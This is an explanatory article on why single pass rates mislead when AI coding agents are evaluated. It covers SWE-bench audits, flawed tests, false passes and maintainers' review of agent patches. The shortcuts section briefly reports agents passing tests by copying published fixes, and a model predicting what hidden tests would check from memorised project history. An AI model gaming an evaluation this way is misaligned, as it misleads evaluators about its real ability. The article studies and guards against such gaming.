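# Limits of pass rates in evaluating AI coding agents, and how to score stages and requirements

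## How coding agents are scored, and what a pass rate records

A coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task in steps. It reads files, edits code and runs commands, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. Researchers and companies compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with tests for the finished code. They usually report a single number, the pass rate, which is the share of tasks on which the agent's final code passes all the tests. On most benchmarks the agent does not see the tests while it works, so they are called hidden tests.

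The model works through a scaffold, a program that gives it instructions and tools, runs the commands it writes and returns the output. The trajectory is the full record of one run, including every action and what came back. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced a scaffold of the same name and printed a complete trajectory from it. The task came from Requests, a Python library for sending web requests. A user had complained that the library turned the binary string b'GET' into the literal text "b'GET'", which caused requests to return a 404 error.

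The run took ten commands. The agent searched for the file sessions.py, opened it, searched inside it for the faulty function call and jumped to line 428, where it inserted a check that decodes binary strings first. It then created a small script, filled it with code that sends a request with a binary method, and ran it. After getting a success message, it deleted the script and submitted its change.

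The agent wrote in its first note that it needed to replicate the bug, but it ran its script only after the fix, so it never had evidence that the script would have failed on the old code. The project's maintainers had fixed the line differently, by calling an existing helper function. Yang and colleagues found that the two fixes behave identically, but added that the agent's version could be harder to maintain. The benchmark records only that the task was solved.

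A score also depends on both the model and the scaffold it runs in. On the same 300 repair tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% inside SWE-agent and 11.0% with only a Linux command line. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) cites a wider spread for GPT-4 on those tasks, from 2.7% in an early scaffold to 28.3% in a later one. The default leaderboard view on the SWE-bench website now controls for this by comparing all models in the same small scaffold.

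### The benchmarks

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI wrote the problems by hand because models train on public code, which already contains solutions to many published exercises. The model receives the first line of a function and a short description, and must write the rest. In one problem, the function must return the sum of all odd numbers in even positions of a list. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average.

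*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, the same year. Crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge wrote its 974 problems, each with a solution and three tests. The solutions average 6.8 lines. MBPP departs from the usual pattern by showing the model the three tests in the prompt. Austin and colleagues checked whether models merely copied the expected answers, and found that solutions tended to work on further test cases too, with occasional exceptions.

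SWE-bench moved testing from single functions to whole projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects on the hosting site GitHub. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They ran the tests before and after each human change, and dropped every candidate that failed to install or in which no test switched from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. The agent gets the issue text and the codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and must produce a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The reference patch is the merged human fix, which changes an average of 32.8 lines in 1.7 files.

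The result depends on two kinds of test. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the reference patch and pass after it, so they show whether the reported problem is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after, and catch damage to features that already worked. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, so on a typical task whether the bug counts as fixed depends on a single test.

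Most recent scores come from two later sets of tasks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and published 500 that passed. SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,865 larger tasks, 731 of them public. Its reference patches average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. The agent also receives a written list of requirements and, where the tests call particular functions, the names of those functions.

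### From attempts to a score

A language model can give a different answer each time it attempts a problem. Chen and colleagues therefore reported pass@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k attempts passes. The obvious method is to make k attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any of them passes, but the result swings a good deal from one trial to the next. They instead make a larger number of attempts n, count the c attempts that pass, and compute for each problem

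pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

If three of ten attempts pass and k is 2, there are C(7, 2) = 21 ways to draw two failures and C(10, 2) = 45 ways to draw any two attempts, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 0.533. With k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, here 0.3. Chen and colleagues showed that estimating pass@2 directly from this rate, as 1 − (1 − 0.3)² = 0.51, is biased. The result is too low on average because squaring an estimated failure rate tends to overstate the true chance of two failures.

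What a pass rate means depends on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Chen and colleagues' model Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. A user would need some way to pick out the working attempt to benefit from the higher rate, and most users do not have the hidden tests. For a further-trained version of Codex, at least one of a hundred attempts passed the tests on 77.5% of problems. When only the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability was counted, the rate was 44.5%. *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on a later Python benchmark, notes that most developers report k = 1 but that n, the number of attempts generated per problem, varies widely. One team used 200 attempts for some models and 20 for others.

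On SWE-bench the usual figure is also pass@1, and it goes by the name of resolve rate. The evaluator restores the project to its state before the human fix, adds the tests, applies the agent's patch and runs everything. A patch that will not apply, even after an automatic attempt to mend its format, scores zero. Otherwise the task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes. Jimenez and colleagues named the six possible outcomes for a patch that does apply:

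| Fail-to-pass tests | All pass-to-pass tests pass | At least one pass-to-pass test fails |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | Resolved | Breaking Resolved |
| Some pass | Partially Resolved | Work in Progress |
| None pass | No-Op | Regression |

Only the first cell receives credit. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) defends this strict rule, arguing that it reveals every kind of failure, including the less obvious ones. The rule lost little information for early models, since most of their unresolved patches passed no fail-to-pass tests. Giving credit for each passed test would also have limited benefit, because only 40% of SWE-bench tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests. The middle row of the table cannot occur on the other 60%.

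### What the number is good for

Researchers used to evaluate generated code mostly by comparing its text with a reference solution rather than by running it. Chen and colleagues checked one such measure, BLEU, which scores shared wording, and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. In the Requests run, the agent's fix worked, but a text comparison would have marked it down because the agent added three lines where the maintainers had swapped one function call for another. With tests, any solution that behaves as specified passes, however it is written.

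Running tests also takes less work than reviewing patches by hand. Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025), in their survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, point out that reading every patch is impractical for routine evaluation on hundreds of tasks. Test results should also be repeatable, with the same patch getting the same verdict each time it is tested in the same fixed environment. The agent's own work is less stable. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on 300 tasks, the average share it solved barely changed, but which tasks it solved varied considerably more.

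A pass rate is a decent measure only of how often a particular model, in a particular scaffold, ends with code that passes a particular set of tests. The result depends partly on the quality of the tests, some of which are flawed. Even perfect tests would leave out most of what happened during the run.

### What the number leaves out

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 repair tasks and each resolves 60. The figures below are invented.

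| How the failed runs went wrong | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Never opened the file that needed the change | 28 | 3 |
| Opened the right file but wrote a wrong fix | 6 | 9 |
| Fixed the bug but broke something else | 4 | 22 |
| Ran out of steps without a patch | 2 | 6 |
| Total failed | 40 | 40 |

Both agents score 60%, so a leaderboard would show a tie. Agent A mostly fails at finding the code, so its developers should probably work on search. Agent B almost always finds the code but doesn't check its work. Running the project's existing tests before submitting might help it pass many of those 22 tasks, but would do little for Agent A. The two are also different to work with, because a reviewer who confirms that Agent B fixed the reported bug may well miss the damage elsewhere.

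Real agents with similar pass rates can also fail in different ways. Deng and colleagues ran several models on the public SWE-bench Pro tasks with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, resolved 25.9%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 resolved 22.7%. Claude Opus 4.1 had submitted a patch in 74.2% of its failed runs, compared with 27.2% for GPT-5. These shares may be inaccurate, because the same analysis lists 789 failed runs for another model on a set of 731 tasks, but counting errors probably don't explain a gap this wide.

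The score also doesn't measure how an agent uses error messages. In the standard form of HumanEval and MBPP, the model writes the function in one go without access to a compiler or interpreter, and the evaluator then runs the tests without returning the output. A high score on either is therefore no evidence that a model can debug. In the first SWE-bench evaluations, the model also wrote its patch without running anything, working from the issue and some retrieved files. The best model in the original study, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues.

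Agents on SWE-bench can now run code, and Yang and colleagues found that after the first few turns SWE-agent mostly alternated between editing and executing it. With GPT-4 Turbo, 51.7% of its runs on the full benchmark included at least one failed edit, typically one that the scaffold's syntax checker rejected. One agent might use the checker's message to correct the line at once, while another might make five more guesses before it writes valid code. If both final patches pass, both runs get the same score.

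*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extends this criticism to the field in general. Its main example is SWE-bench, which evaluates agents solely by their final resolve rate, even though the agent works through a long repair. The paper says this rate "does not effectively pinpoint what is happening within agentic systems" to raise or lower it. It also argues that pass@1 gives developers little feedback and hides problems that arise along the way. It compares this kind of evaluation to judging a student by multiple-choice tests.

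"Agent-as-a-Judge" also criticizes three common benchmarks for not covering much of an actual development process. HumanEval consists of algorithm puzzles, MBPP of simple exercises, and SWE-bench mainly of repairs. The paper warns that some developers had begun to build mechanisms for individual SWE-bench tasks, which can raise a score without making an agent better at anything else. It proposes DevAI, a benchmark that splits each task into separately checkable requirements.

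The complaint about diagnosis seems right. Zhuge and colleagues base part of their case on the premise that agents think like humans and so should be evaluated as humans are, but the complaint holds without that premise. A single yes or no at the end of a process with many steps leaves out information about the steps, whoever or whatever carries them out. It is less clear that this is a reason not to use pass rates at all. Someone choosing an agent for routine bug fixes may reasonably care about the outcome first, and a developer who wants causes can read the trajectories. Jiang and colleagues take roughly this position. They regard separate benchmarks for finding code or reproducing bugs as diagnostic tools to use alongside the resolve rate, because an agent can find the right code and still write a wrong patch.

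The resolve rate is still the most commonly reported measure. A survey by Jiang and colleagues, first posted in December 2025 and since extended, covers 242 papers published between October 2023 and May 2026, and 76.4% of them report the resolve rate. Some of these papers study only one part of the work, such as finding the faulty code, so the share is probably higher among papers that evaluate complete repairs.

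OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that the best models' scores on the public SWE-bench Pro tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The same audit estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Models certainly improved, but the conditions of the runs probably changed too. The starting figure matches GPT-5's score at its medium reasoning setting under Deng and colleagues' limit of 50 turns and $2 per task. At the high setting, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under that limit and 41.8% in the paper's main results, for which Deng and colleagues state no cost limit, a difference of 16 points with the same model. Readers can't tell from the two headline percentages alone how much of the 57-point rise came from better models and how much from better scaffolds or larger budgets, or which stage of the work improved.

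## Checking whether the tests accept right answers and reject wrong ones

Pass rates are calculated as if every test verdict were correct, but some are wrong. A false pass is a run whose code passes the tests without doing what the task asked, and a false failure is a run whose code does what the task asked but fails the tests. False passes raise the score and false failures lower it, so a benchmark can contain many of both and still produce a plausible average.

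An evaluator who has estimated how often each error occurs can correct the score. Let p be the measured pass rate, a the share of passes that are wrong, and b the share of failures that are right. Then

true rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

The first term counts correct solutions that passed, and the second counts correct solutions that failed. Suppose an agent passes 80% of tasks, and reviewers find that 10% of the passing solutions are wrong and 25% of the failing ones are correct. Its true pass rate is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.77. The measured rate is only three points too high, even though 13% of the verdicts were wrong.

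With the same error rates, an agent that passes 30% of tasks has a true pass rate of 0.27 + 0.175 = 0.445, or 44.5%. Its score is almost 15 points too low because it has far more failed solutions that might be correct. The measured gap between the two agents is 50 points, but the true gap is 32.5.

a and b differ from agent to agent, so an evaluator can't safely reuse values from another study. Most of a weak agent's rejected solutions really are wrong. A strong agent may solve nearly all the tasks with sound tests and fail mainly on those with broken tests, which would make its b much higher.

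### Correct fixes that fail

OpenAI screened SWE-bench Verified to remove unfair tests, but a later review still found many flawed tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 tasks reviewed (59.4%). The company had selected tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged.

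In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation detail, which caused many working fixes to fail. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour not mentioned in the task description. Another 5.1% had various other problems.

The task pylint-4551 has the first kind of flaw. Pylint is a tool that checks Python code, and a user asked for its diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code that state what type a value should have. The developer who made the change wrote a new function called get_annotation, and the project's tests import that function by name. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error before any test checks a diagram.

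The second kind of flaw affects sympy-18199, a task from a library for symbolic mathematics. The original pull request fixed three issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, and the tests cover all three. The task description includes only the last issue, that the function misses the root zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed this issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

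The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark. That is a minimum, since nobody audited the other 362. Those were mostly tasks that o3 solved reliably, so their tests evidently accept at least some correct fixes. But the audit was unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because it looked at tasks that a model failed, and models seldom fail tasks with lenient tests.

The 16.4% is also not a value for b, because it is a share of tasks and b is a share of one agent's failed runs. A flawed task produces a false failure only when the agent writes a correct fix for it. The figure is more useful for setting a rough ceiling on scores. If no agent could pass the 82 tasks by solving them as described, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, up only six points in half a year.

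Five months after recommending that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI published a similar audit of that benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter compared the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. In one review of those 286, AI agents with access to the code and the test environment investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. That review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In a second review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

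The engineers and the AI agents broadly agreed about what was wrong. In 74% of cases, the engineers' labels overlapped with the categories that the agents had assigned. The two groups differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

OpenAI builds models that these benchmarks rank, so it has some interest in blaming failures on the tests. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that the company published its findings but not its labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't remove the broken tasks and recompute a score, or dispute particular decisions. But the two published examples from SWE-bench Verified are convincing, and anyone can check them against the projects' public history.

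Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, also audited SWE-bench Pro's graders and reported 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. These percentages are probably shares of all runs, because they add up to 33% and VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the audit found wrong verdicts on roughly a third of the runs it reviewed. If so, they can't be used as a and b in the formula, and the true rate is the measured rate minus 8 points plus 25. For an agent that passes half its tasks, a would be 16% and b would be 50%, twice the reported figures.

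A correct fix can also fail for reasons unrelated to what the tests check. When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it noted that the software environments were sometimes hard to set up reliably, which could make tests fail regardless of what the agent had written. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, lists typical causes on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, such as tests that need network access and projects that are incompatible with the specified versions of other packages. It leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines.

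### Wrong fixes that pass

False passes are easier to overlook because developers tend to investigate failures but not successes. The usual way to find them is to add tests and see which previously passing solutions fail.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, used a tool called EvalPlus to expand HumanEval's tests from a handful per problem to an average of 764. ChatGPT read each problem's reference solution and wrote about 30 difficult inputs. A program then produced many more by making small changes to them, such as adding one to a number or dropping an item from a list. Running the reference solution on each input gave the expected output.

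GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% with the additional tests. One incorrect solution that had passed the original tests, written by ChatGPT, was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. The original inputs happened not to reveal the mistake. The additional tests also changed the ranking. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests, but both scored higher than ChatGPT on the extended ones.

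The method depends on correct reference solutions, and 18 of the 164 were faulty. One, a function that checks dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because of missing brackets. Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164. For 83 problems, they also specified which inputs are allowed, so that solutions would not fail on inputs they were never meant to handle.

Repository tasks have no such clean boundary between allowed and forbidden inputs, and a new test has to fit into a large project. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o find where to add tests in a project's test files and write them, for an average of $1.60 per task. They ran each new test on the reference patch and on the agents' passing patches. When the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

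One task, from the plotting library seaborn, required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in x and y. The original test removed x and y values from the same rows. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from x and y separately, which works as long as equal numbers are missing. When only an x value was missing, the two lists had different lengths and the function stopped with an error.

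The team found 26 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified and 23 in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark that is easier to run. Of the patches that passed those tests, 92 of 584 (15.7%) were wrong in Verified and 170 of 599 (28.4%) were wrong in Lite. These percentages cover only tasks already known to have weak tests, so they overstate the share of passing patches that are wrong in either benchmark as a whole.

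*UTBoost* also found errors in how SWE-bench reads test results. A small program extracts the results from a log, and it often recorded other text as the name of a test. In one Django task, it recorded a test called "Tests altering of the primary key." Correcting the test lists changed the records of 54.2% of Verified tasks and exposed 79 more wrong passes. With both repairs, 11 of 45 leaderboard positions on Verified changed, although the scores barely moved. The leading agent went from 55.0% to 53.6% and the runner-up from 54.2% to 53.6%, which left them tied.

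A tie between two agents that had been less than a point apart is not very alarming. But *UTBoost* could find only some of the false passes, because it needed tasks that at least one agent had already solved and relied on a model that was not especially strong. Two other studies suggest the problem is larger.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) started with 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's test files and ignored failures that concerned only coding style. On average, 7.8% of the passing patches failed at least one of these tests, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points.

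They then had a model write tests to detect any difference in behaviour between an agent's patch and the reference patch. They kept a test only if it passed all 20 times on one patch and failed at least once on the other. By this measure, 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the reference. A difference is not necessarily a mistake, so they examined a sample of 77 patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right. They could not judge the other 51 (66.2%) because the issue did not specify the relevant behaviour.

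One of the wrong patches concerned SymPy's class for points in a plane. With a certain setting switched off, the library raised an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever that setting was off, which removed the false error but also let through coordinates that really are imaginary.

Wang and colleagues estimated that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates scores by about six points. The 11% counts only the patches they were sure were wrong. If all the undecidable patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%. More testing would not narrow this range, because judging those patches requires a decision about what the software should do.

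*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, reports a higher rate. Its system first generated tests for untested code near the change. A model then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed all the tests so far, and the system added tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 19.8% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified (2,184 of 11,041). The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent fell to fifth place.

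The new tests may themselves be unfair. *SWE-ABS* includes two safeguards: a model looks for tests tied to details of the reference patch, and the system loosens any test that rejects a rewritten patch judged equivalent to the reference. Even so, its main example is debatable. The task was to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The reference patch converts the password to text first, and 25 agent patches did not. An added test used a non-text password, and all 25 failed. A careful developer might include that conversion, but the paper's summary of the issue does not mention non-text passwords, and OpenAI's engineers might have classed the new test as a check of unrequested behaviour.

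The 19.8% may therefore include some correct patches. It is within the 11% to 31% range implied by Wang and colleagues' sample, although the agents were different. *SWE-ABS* also found that tests for a sample of SWE-bench Pro tasks needed strengthening about as often as those for Verified tasks, so the harder tasks did not have better tests.

### Memorised fixes and other shortcuts

A pass can also be misleading when the code is correct. SWE-bench's projects and their human fixes are public, so a model may have seen both during training. If it writes the fix from memory, the patch works and the tests are right to accept it, so neither a nor b changes. But the score is then weak evidence of how the agent would do on a private codebase.

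OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter, edit_only, which the description does not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter was added around Django 4.1 and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had each task's description, tests and reference patch, and could use up to 15 turns to elicit details without revealing them. A judge model rated the replies, and for the strongest cases another model checked that GPT-5 had not leaked the answer. All three models reproduced the human-written fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced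 a fix, including line numbers. Claude quoted a comment from the changed code word for word.

The probe shows that contamination exists but not how much it raises scores, because OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorised. It also shows what a model can recall under persistent questioning, which may be more than the model uses while working on a task. The same method found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro. Two months later, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI added a footnote about evidence of memorisation to GPT-5.5's score on that benchmark.

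*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) offers an indirect check by testing agents on recent GitHub issues. They scored far lower than on SWE-bench with identical settings. Recent issues may be harder, so a comparison within the new set is more informative. The best agent resolved 22.96% of issues from projects that SWE-bench also uses and 18.89% of those from other projects, although the other projects were smaller. Familiarity with SWE-bench's projects would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap is small, at about four percentage points.

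Some agents also pass the tests without doing the task, for example by finding the published fix and copying it. Epoch AI guards against this by blocking network access and deleting each project's version history from after the issue. Scores from environments with and without such precautions are hard to compare.

### Why the estimates disagree

Before OpenAI's audit, the best-known estimate of the share of flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified was much lower. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a report for Epoch AI, put it at 5 to 10%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its website but still cites that range. A small check by maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects suggests an even lower rate. As part of a larger review of agents' patches, they looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected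 fix for only one issue.

| Who checked | What they looked at | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 138 Verified tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 flawed, at least 16.4% of the benchmark |
| Brand and Denain | 40 of the 85 Verified tasks that none of five leading agents solved | 14 flawed, from which they estimated 5–10% of the benchmark |
| Maintainers of three projects | Failed patches for 27 Verified issues | A valid fix rejected for 1 issue (3.7%) |

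Part of the gap between the first two rows comes from the choice of tasks. Brand and Denain found flaws in 35% of the tasks they inspected. That rate gives about 6% of the benchmark when applied to all the tasks that no leading agent had solved. They reached 10% by assuming the same pattern among tasks that only one or two of the five agents had solved. OpenAI started from a larger group, which included tasks that o3 solved in only some runs. If 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks had been flawed, that would have been 48 tasks, or 9.7% of the benchmark.

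The increase from 9.7% to 16.4% must have another cause, since OpenAI's reviewers found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks they reviewed. More lenient standards at Epoch AI don't seem to explain it, because Brand and Denain deliberately counted doubtful cases as flawed, including a task whose description mentioned negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each task, and they may have noticed more flaws.

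The maintainers' result estimates b, the share of failed patches that are right, rather than the share of flawed tasks. With 27 issues, it is compatible with any rate from almost zero to about 19%. The patches were not a random sample, and the three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) did not include pylint or SymPy, the sources of OpenAI's two examples. The maintainers also judged patches more strictly, since they were deciding whether they would merge them. A working fix in poor style could fail both the tests and the maintainers' review.

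For an agent that passes 80% of tasks, a b of 3.7% would add less than one point to the score, and a b of 25% would add five. Given OpenAI's findings, 3.7% looks too low for today's strongest agents, because their remaining failures are concentrated on the tasks most likely to be broken. It may be about right for a weak agent.

### An audit an evaluator can carry out

The following procedure combines the methods that worked in these studies. It assumes that the benchmark consists of repair tasks with reference patches, and that the evaluator has kept the agent's patches and trajectories.

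1. **Test the benchmark without an agent.** Run every task's tests on the unmodified code and on the reference patch, several times each. Every test should give the expected result each time. Compare the test names in the results with those in the project's test files, to catch the log-reading errors that *UTBoost* found. Repair or drop any task that misbehaves, and record why.

2. **Close the shortcuts.** Cut off network access during the run and remove any project history from after the issue. Search the trajectories of passing runs for signs that the agent found the answer instead of working it out.

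3. **Draw random samples from the passes and from the failures.** A sample of hard tasks is good for finding broken tests, but it can't supply a or b. On a 500-task benchmark with a pass rate of 80%, it is feasible to review all 100 failures and 100 of the 400 passes. If 10 of those passes turn out to be wrong, the corrected score has a sampling error of about four points either way. Nearly all of the uncertainty then comes from the passes, so any spare time should go to reviewing more of them.

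4. **Review the failures.** For each one, find the test that failed and ask whether a competent developer could have known what it demands from the issue and the surrounding code. Unstated function names and behaviour from other issues are the commonest faults. If the demand was unreasonable, check whether the patch does what the issue did ask for. Only then is it a false failure.

5. **Review the passes.** Run the project's full set of tests, leaving out those that check only style. Then generate tests that separate the agent's patch from the reference patch, and repeat them to weed out unstable ones. A person should reject a patch only when the issue, or behaviour the project already had, supports the test that it fails.

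6. **Use at least two reviewers and allow "cannot tell".** Reviewers should reach their own view before they see a model's analysis, as the engineers did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro. Compute the corrected score twice, once with the undecidable cases counted as right and once with them counted as wrong.

7. **Check for memorised fixes.** Ask the model for the fix while giving it only the task's identifier or a line of the description. If possible, compare its score with that on similar tasks created after its training data ends. A large drop on tasks of similar difficulty is a reason to distrust the older score, whatever a and b turn out to be.

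8. **Publish the details with the score.** Ganhotra argues that no leaderboard should appear without an audit trail. It should contain the audit's results, the unstated requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on the cleaner tasks. Add the label for every reviewed task, so that others can recompute the result when they disagree with a decision.

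## Asking whether maintainers would accept a passing patch

Maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, may not want a patch even if it does everything requested in the issue, because they will have to look after the code for years. In the Requests run described earlier, a reviewer might have asked why the agent didn't call the project's existing helper function.

Reviewers check for things that a benchmark's tests seldom cover. They consider whether other developers can follow the code and whether it keeps to the project's conventions on names, layout and error handling. They look for side effects, such as a slower function or a changed default in a feature that has no tests. They also ask whether the agent made the change in the right place. If a check added to one function stops the reported error but three other functions still accept the same bad data, the fix probably belongs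 in code that all four share.

### METR's review of 296 patches

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied how often maintainers would merge agents' patches that pass SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

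The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, and 265 of those had passed the tests. The other 31 were used in the check for wrongly failed patches described in the previous section. The main analysis counts every patch that failed the tests as one a maintainer would reject.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 randomly chosen human reference patches. They worked on GitHub, as they would with a real proposal, and METR did not tell them which patches came from people. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated the patch's progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. They saw the same issue several times with different patches, which could have made them harsher or more lenient over time. METR spread these patches over separate rounds and found that the round explained almost none of the variation in their decisions.

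The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged every one of them. METR took this as the score that fully acceptable work would get from these reviewers, and divided each model's rate by it:

adjusted rate = share of tasks with an accepted patch / share of human patches accepted

If maintainers accept a model's patch on 34% of tasks, the model's adjusted acceptance rate is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. The test pass rate needs no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

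On average, the test pass rate was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted maintainer rate, with a standard error of 2.7. The gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment. Together, these gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks but produced an acceptable patch on only about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the agents' passing patches, compared with 68% of the human ones.

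The control group had only 47 patches, so the 68% has a sampling error of about 13 points either way, which METR left out of its error margins. At the ends of that range, the average gap would still be about 16 or 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches, because that code is already in their projects. That would raise the 68% and make the agents look worse by comparison.

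Many rejected patches were close to acceptable. The maintainers rated 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches. But when METR counted every passing patch above 80% as a success, the agents' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores.

The gap varied by project: 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so their gaps could reflect either the project's standards or the reviewer's own strictness.

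METR also converted both rates into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in the time a person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about 50 minutes based on test results and 8 minutes based on maintainers' decisions. The exact values are uncertain because SWE-bench Verified has a narrow range of task lengths, but METR considers the large difference robust.

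The evidence on progress over time is much weaker, and the study doesn't establish that the gap between the maintainer rate and the test pass rate is growing. The adjusted maintainer rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5, which is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On the scikit-learn tasks, the maintainer rate rose faster than the test pass rate.

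### Why the maintainers said no

The review form listed three reasons for rejecting a patch. "Core functionality" meant that the patch did not properly fix the issue or had bugs of its own, "breaks other code" meant that it caused damage elsewhere, and "code quality" covered wordy code and departures from the project's standards. Most patches rejected for either of the first two reasons are false passes that better tests could catch. Better tests would not help with code quality, because the code works.

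The reasons changed from model to model:

| Comparison | What changed |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Many more accepted patches, but also more that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 | Hardly any more accepted patches, but many that would have failed the tests now had only quality problems |
| Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mainly better code quality |
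| GPT-5 against the Claude models | Substantially weaker code quality |

The step to Claude Opus 4 would have looked like a clear gain on a leaderboard but almost no gain to a maintainer counting merges. The leaderboard leaves out poor style, and the merge count leaves out that a working patch in poor style is usually easier to repair than one that doesn't work. Each rejection is recorded under one main reason, so a patch that was both wrong and badly written may be counted only as wrong, which makes the count of quality problems a minimum.

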